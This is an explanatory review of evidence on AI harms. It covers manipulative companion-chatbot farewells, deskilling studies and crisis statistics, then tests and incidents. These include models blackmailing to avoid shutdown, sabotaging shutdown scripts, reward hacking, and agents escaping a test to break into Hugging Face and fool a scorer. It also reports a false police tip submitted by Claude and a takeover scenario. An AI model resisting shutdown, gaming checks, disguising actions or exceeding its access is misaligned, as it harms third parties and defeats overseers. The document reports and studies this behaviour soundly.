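Companion apps have a chance to prolong a conversation whenever a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six apps, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each. Manipulative replies included guilt ("You're leaving already?"), claims that the chatbot needed the user, and role-play in which it grabbed the user's arm. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none, so an app can offer company without manipulating users who want to leave.

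To test whether a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking, researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with one for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After the chatbot said it wanted to tell them "one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Replies that appealed to guilt, sounded needy or described grabbing the user's arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but by less.

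The hook kept people chatting out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The more aggressive replies made users angry, and some stayed to complain. In a sample of users who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and a few offered to come back later. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a bond with the chatbot.

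This is close to wanting without liking, but it lasts only a minute or two. Answering someone who has one more thing to say is ordinary good manners, and the polite farewell gave people nothing to answer. The experiment shows that companies can increase engagement without improving the product, but not that such chatbot replies make anyone dependent.

The most effective method, the curiosity hook, may not drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies. They were much more inclined to abandon the app if the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm or claimed to need the user. The curiosity hook didn't have this effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all of these replies and kept whichever raised engagement without losing customers would keep the hook.

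### Learning with AI and working without it

A different kind of slow harm would occur if people who relied on AI for a task never learned to do it themselves. Researchers can test for this directly by taking the AI away. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did so with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Then everyone took an exam without help.

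The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had worked without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the group without AI. The hint-giving design removed the harm, but the improvement during practice did not carry over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

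Adults at work can also learn less when they use AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial from the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The trial was small and tested people immediately, and some of those who scored poorly might have caught up within a week on the job.

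Three trials of AI tutors from 2026 had quite different results. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a tutor based on its own Gemini models. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from 50th place to about 40th in a group of 100. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor could widen gaps within a class even while raising the average score.

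Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. Students seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the service without it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that across 30 instructors at an American university, course sections with access to an AI tutor finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course.

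Differences in supervision may explain part of this. Teachers ran the sessions in Sierra Leone, while a university student with a deadline can use a tutor to avoid the work. But the trials also differed in country, age, subject and software, so nobody can tell from three results which difference mattered. A better test would give the same tutor to similar classes and have a teacher direct its use in only half of them.

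People can lose a skill without becoming dependent on a chatbot. The Turkish students could presumably have stopped using theirs at any time, but they had little reason to because it was helping them get the answers right.

### Years, rare cases, children and whole societies

Extending a month's trends over several years would be misleading. If sadness at parting had kept rising at the rate Kirk and colleagues measured, it would have crossed the entire 100-point scale within a year. More likely, it would level off or people would get bored and leave, although a few people might be exceptions. Researchers could find out by contacting the same participants again, which is far cheaper than running a new trial, but by then many in the comparison groups will have started using chatbots.

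Severe harm may also be too rare for trials to detect. Suppose a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a serious mental health crisis each year. A four-week trial of 2,000 users would then have an expected 0.015 crises, and it would take about 65 such trials to expect one. Researchers would also be trying to prevent these crises. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about the trial, but it is almost no evidence of what happens to a person in crisis who is alone with a chatbot.

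The experiments on companion chatbots, flattery and farewells described here all recruited adults, many of them around 40. Teenagers could be more vulnerable, or they might tire of the chatbot sooner. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial that gave fourteen-year-olds a chatbot designed to make them attached. It might allow researchers to remove a feature, such as manipulative farewells, from an app that teenagers already use, and then check whether the teenagers slept more or saw more of their friends.

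Effects on a whole society are harder still to measure, because a trial compares people who live in the same society. If chatbots made everybody a little less likely to phone a friend, people in the comparison group would get fewer calls too. If both groups became equally lonely, the measured effect would be zero. Researchers can partly solve this by assigning whole schools or towns to each condition, but they can't do the same for a country's courts, newspapers and ministries.

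## Observation of users: surveys over time, usage records and case reports

Surveys, usage records and case reports can cover the longer periods and rare crises that short trials miss, but the people in them choose how much they use a chatbot.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both times, the researchers asked participants about their wellbeing, how large a part chatbots played in their daily lives, whether they used chatbots for company, and how freely they confided in them.

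People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. By then they were also more likely to use chatbots for company and to confide in them, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start. But 108 of the 439 users, about a quarter, had stopped altogether within the year.

People who were most involved with chatbots at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would have predicted. They also spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may be displacing human company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes Zhang calling AI companionship a "social snack", a short-term fix that lacks what people need in the long run. That would fit the trials De Freitas reviewed,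 in which a chatbot relieved loneliness each day but the relief did not accumulate from day to day.

The associations are small. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time in company, and that difference was associated with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but their estimate for the unexplained part is larger, at 0.06, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

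The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot instead, and their answers would look the same as if the chatbot use had come first.

Of the original 1,182 people, 743 (63%) did not return. Most had left Prolific, the website that recruited them, but the dropout was not random, since the heaviest users were less likely to return and people with low wellbeing were more likely to. This makes some of the averages misleading. Life satisfaction appears to fall from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, who tended to be less happy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning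 from what they knew at the start. They could not correct for what happened afterwards, such as a user becoming so absorbed in chatbots that he stopped answering surveys.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

A survey taken at one moment can make chatbots look harmful even if they have no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and 30% of the lonely adults use a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 60 of the 140 users are lonely (43%), compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%). In this example, the gap exists because lonely people were more likely to try the chatbot, and the chatbot made nobody lonely.

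Repeated surveys let researchers check which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

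Both results could be right, since someone can feel more isolated without losing any friends. But answers to a single question also reflect passing moods, and testing two measures in two directions makes a chance finding more likely. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

Knowing which change came first doesn't rule out a common cause either, such as a move to a new city. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland faced this problem when they compared Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika with posts by similar people. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But the 18 users of AI companions whom the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness,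 grief or a breakup. Someone whose partner has just left may have written much like anyone else the month before, so matching people on their earlier posts would not account for the breakup.

The amount of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. When Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, usage did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use did.

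### Small percentages of a very large number

Companies can study their users without recruiting participants, because they already hold the users' conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as loneliness, affection or pet names. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among the thousand heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

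Most power users rarely or never showed most of these signs. Those in the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's conversations changed little, while a few users became more emotionally involved and others less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused these changes. Their figures also shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT as a whole, since voice conversations showed most of the signs three to ten times as often as typed ones.

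OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported rates for all weekly users. Platformer converted these rates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column below applies the same rates to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, although the true rates may have changed since.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
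|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly, and the total over a year could be much higher if different people are in crisis each week.

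Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 500 of a million users are in crisis. A system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,400 people, nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Such a system will also miss people who never mention their troubles to a chatbot.

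Even perfect counts wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some of those 1.2 million people would have been planning suicide even without ChatGPT, and some may have got help through it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, which OpenAI's records can't provide. The figures do show that a very large number of vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT, so even a small change in how it answers them could matter a great deal.

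### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

Chatbots can also harm people who aren't in crisis by doing their thinking for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or leave personal decisions to Claude. In some of the worst exchanges, users thought relatives or spies were watching them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, users had Claude write all their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

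Claude posed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (48,000 a day at the same volume) and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018% (18,000 a day). They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

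This extrapolation assumes that people use other chatbots as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of these carried a moderate or higher risk, compared with around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate could be much higher for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters.

The severity ratings are also rough. Another version of Claude graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement.

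Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others. Williams and colleagues had found that training on approval could teach a model to exploit simulated users, and the thumbs-up ratings suggest that real users' approval could reward some of the same behaviour. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with at least a moderate risk also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

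They also suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but defer to it too much, important work could drift away from what people value. They can't test this with their data, because they didn't track what happened in anyone's workplace after the conversations.

### What companies can see in their records

A company knows which model wrote each reply, what the user said next and whether the user came back. It could notice a change in behaviour within hours of an update, which a yearly survey couldn't do. But when a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether they have recovered, switched to a rival's product or come to harm. It also lacks basic facts that researchers would want to adjust for. OpenAI, for example, didn't collect users' gender when Phang and colleagues did their analysis.

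Privacy limits what even AI companies' own researchers can examine. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so they would have missed someone who deferred to Claude a little more each month. Phang and colleagues linked each person's conversations over time, but kept only the labels, not the words. In a later post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI called recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". Outsiders have even less evidence, since the companies decide what to measure and whether to publish it.

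### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

Loss of skill is easier to measure than loss of judgement, at least in jobs where someone can check the answer. Endoscopists search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

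The 19 doctors had spent an average of 27.6 years in medicine. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the many other things that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients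 from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest, which may be partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Another result points to a cause other than lost skill. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the rate before the clinics had AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if the AI helped them, as most trials suggest it should, the patients or the working conditions may have become less favourable.

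In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who no longer have to watch every frame may use their attention better elsewhere. They considered this dangerous only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

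A later Norwegian trial was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI, and did no worse after it was removed than before they had it.

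This trial kept measuring doctors' performance after taking the AI away, and it did not confirm the Polish study, the best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skill. It doesn't refute that study either, because its results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a true fall of about five points. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* remains firmer evidence of harm because it used random assignment, and it studied students who had not yet learned the skill.

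### Delusions, deaths and the companies' answers

The harms that worry people most are too rare for surveys of this size to detect, so most evidence about them comes from individual cases. Sharma and colleagues cite reports linking long chatbot conversations to delusional beliefs and later harm in the real world. A doctor treating such a patient can find out whether he had been ill before, how he was sleeping and what drugs he was taking. The doctor may also be able to tell from the chat log whether the chatbot introduced the belief or only agreed with it. If the delusions faded when the patient stopped using the chatbot and returned when he resumed, that would be fairly strong evidence of cause in his case. But treatment often changes several things at once, as when a hospital patient gets medicine, sleep and a break from his phone in the same week.

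Lawsuits describe cases in more detail, but from the plaintiffs' side. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology companies, announced three new cases against OpenAI in October. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT for three months. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness, and that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that ChatGPT manipulated them for months until they developed psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The plaintiffs have not yet proved these allegations.

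The logs should settle some of this, including whether the chatbot raised the subject unprompted, but they can't show what would have happened to the boy without the chatbot. Among 1.2 billion users, some will die by suicide every week whatever chatbots do, so even a long list of users who have died is not in itself evidence of harm. What the chatbot said to them matters much more. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how common such harm is, because lawyers choose the clearest cases and other families may never see the conversations.

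OpenAI has acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and said it was working on stronger safeguards for long conversations. In October 2025 it said it had reduced unsatisfactory replies about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65% to 80%, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also added reminders to take breaks.

On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading scored the updated model at 92% and the previous version of GPT-5 at 27%. This was a large improvement, but the earlier model, then the default in ChatGPT, had failed most of the test. OpenAI wrote the standard itself, and the clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

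The company also points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of ChatGPT's many users are bound to experience it. This is a good reason not to blame ChatGPT for every user in crisis, but it doesn't refute the claim that particular replies made a particular person worse.

### The dispute over "AI addiction"

"AI addiction" is not an established diagnosis, and most researchers who follow chatbot users measure something looser. Zhang and colleagues' scale of how intensively people use chatbots includes whether they would be sorry to lose them, and the average answer at the start was 4.97 out of 7. Many people would also be sorry to lose a useful service they aren't addicted to. The average was only 3.54 for feeling out of touch after a while without the chatbots, which is closer to what most people mean by addiction. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance is stricter, since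 it covers only attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

Gaming disorder, which WHO includes in its International Classification of Diseases, is a possible model for diagnosing harmful AI use. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. Playing for long hours is not enough for a diagnosis. No one was diagnosed by a standard like this in any of the surveys or usage records described here.

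A recognised diagnosis could help people who have tried to stop and failed, because it would make treatment easier to get and cases easier to count. But compulsive use may be a symptom of another condition. A man who talks to a chatbot all night because he is depressed needs treatment for depression, and a diagnosis named after the product could distract from that.

The word "addiction" also matters less to the gravest cases than one would think from the lawsuits. A chatbot could push someone who isn't addicted to it towards suicide within weeks, while another user could be unable to stop for years without ever reaching a crisis. But the comparison with cigarettes depends on whether people can stop. A quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped, but nobody asked the rest whether they had tried.

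## Tests and incidents in which AI acted outside its limits

Researchers can count how many chatbot users became lonelier, but no AI system has yet caused a mass catastrophe, so the evidence about that danger is indirect. It comes from tests of whether models tend to act against people's wishes, measures of whether they are capable of succeeding if they tried, and incidents that did limited damage. The incidents happen in real settings, but outsiders usually learn only what a company decides to publish.

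Airlines also learn from near misses, but they know from studying crashes which ones to worry about. With AI, people still have to judge that largely from theory.

### Blackmail, shutdown and sabotage in the laboratory

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

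In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the program in 7 runs.

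*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a third experiment, in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Claude's own development where those tricks worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began hiding its intentions and cooperating with malicious actors, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this wider misbehaviour.

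Critics usually object that such tests encourage the behaviour they find. An email about an affair, placed beside an email about a shutdown, strongly suggests a blackmail story, and language models are good at continuing stories. The shutdown test had a different flaw: models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Ambiguity may not explain all the resistance, though, since Schlatter and colleagues later found that some newer models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

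Anthropic has partly accepted the point about stories. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says its newer models no longer blackmail. But even if a model is acting out a story, the emails it sends from a real account still reach people.

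Tests can also make models look safer than they are. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. Upstox reports a similar, moderate effect in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. The percentages therefore can't show how often a model would do these things at work. The tests are more useful for finding failures that developers can then look for elsewhere. Anthropic describes this as the purpose of its 2026 case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to some code.

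### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part.

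OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents had caused, and its repairs happen to wipe their message board |
| 8 July | The tests resume, and agents set up a new board |
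| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes the link public |

OpenAI discovered its own role nine days after the first break-in and about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble. The people handling the July outage didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

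The damage was limited. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with the public models that users download. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the company's engineers struggled to tell the agents' harmless test code from hidden malicious software, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. The agents also used accounts on four other services. Most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed, and a Hugging Face engineer observed that they had simulated every destructive command to the company's cloud systems rather than running it (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The incident also disrupted OpenAI, which paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned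 run in late August.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI (2026) at first thought that the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. A later inquiry by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' written reasoning was mostly about the automated scorer, which they expected to check whether they had found each answer in the proper way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

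The scorer made no such check. OpenAI reports that the whole attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent disguised at least one of its actions. The disguises were small trials aimed at the scorer, not at people, but they altered the same records a human investigator would read.

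The task seems to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The agents kept going when they should have given up. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, but ran it after another agent posted "GO".

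Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. Forlini points out that OpenAI still hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents.

### Loss of control or cheating

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers described the attack as the first real-world loss of control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagrees. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the system did what someone had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI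 intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to pass a test.

They disagree less about what happened than about whether to call it "loss of control". The attack fits the European Union's broad definition, because people failed for days to direct what the agents were doing, but it falls well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a "deviation", the mildest degree.

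The argument for a sudden takeover doesn't require AI to be malicious, so calling the agents' behavior cheating rather than malice is less reassuring than it sounds. It is more reassuring that the agents had a narrow aim and didn't last long. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped.

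Some security engineers blame the test environment. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI took models trained to find weaknesses and put them in an environment with an obvious one, a shared service connected to the outside. He is right that better design would have made the attack much harder. But companies often make ordinary security mistakes, and a system that stays within its limits only when nobody makes one is still dangerous. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped test environments before, and that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do.

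OpenAI's own follow-up suggests that safeguards matter a great deal. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors.

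### False information on a police website

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models including Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

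In October Anthropic disclosed further cases involving everyday websites. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for witnesses. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

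A false tip that Claude submitted was marked as spam, and no detective spent time on it. Other Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or bypassed restrictions on data that websites charged for. Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

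The false tip is poor evidence that Claude wants power, since it would not have helped the model get any. It does support Stix and colleagues' point about malfunctions, that a system with enough access can do harm without any hidden goal. A model that invents a witness statement on a police form might also invent a reading on a hospital chart.

Nobody knows how common such events are. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But a count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly, and companies that search their records thoroughly will look worse than those that don't.

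### How quickly capabilities are growing

METR also estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person takes rather than how long the model takes. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best result was about an hour. METR estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

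At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year, from today's 27 hours of skilled work to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend might slow down, and a model that fails half the time on long tasks would be unreliable at carrying out a plot. The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with answers that a program can check, which leaves out much of what a takeover would need, such as deceiving a suspicious official.

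The trend matters because plans that fail today for lack of skill may succeed in two years, though it is not evidence that a model would attempt them. Groups of agents may also be able to do more than the figures suggest. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the message board achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

Better models also help defenders. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would normally take days. Safeguards on the first commercial models it tried blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so its engineers switched to an open Chinese model that they could run themselves.

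### From these incidents to a mass catastrophe

A catastrophe on the scale that worries the second camp would require much more than a stolen dataset.

| What would have to happen | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| Agents act against their developers' wishes on real systems | Yes, at Hugging Face and on public websites |
| Many agents cooperate on something nobody assigned | Yes, for several days, though some refused and others got in each other's way |
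| Agents hide from people who are looking for them | Only in part, since they disguised a few actions to fool an automated scorer |
| Agents carry on after people try to stop them | Briefly, when they rebuilt the message board that OpenAI had wiped |
| Agents pursue lasting power, beyond the task in hand | Not in these incidents, although some gathered access for the group's general use |
| Agents do mass damage that people cannot repair | No |

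Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes that compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She expects that within about six months of her August essay, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they might come to control it, and eventually the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

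The first part of this scenario is based on things agents have done. The rest depends on companies failing to notice for a long time while governments hand over a great deal of power. The "more than 50%" figure is also an impression, because nobody has measured the full path, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the earlier ones. One group of agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. These agents were more capable than most people expected, but also less competent.

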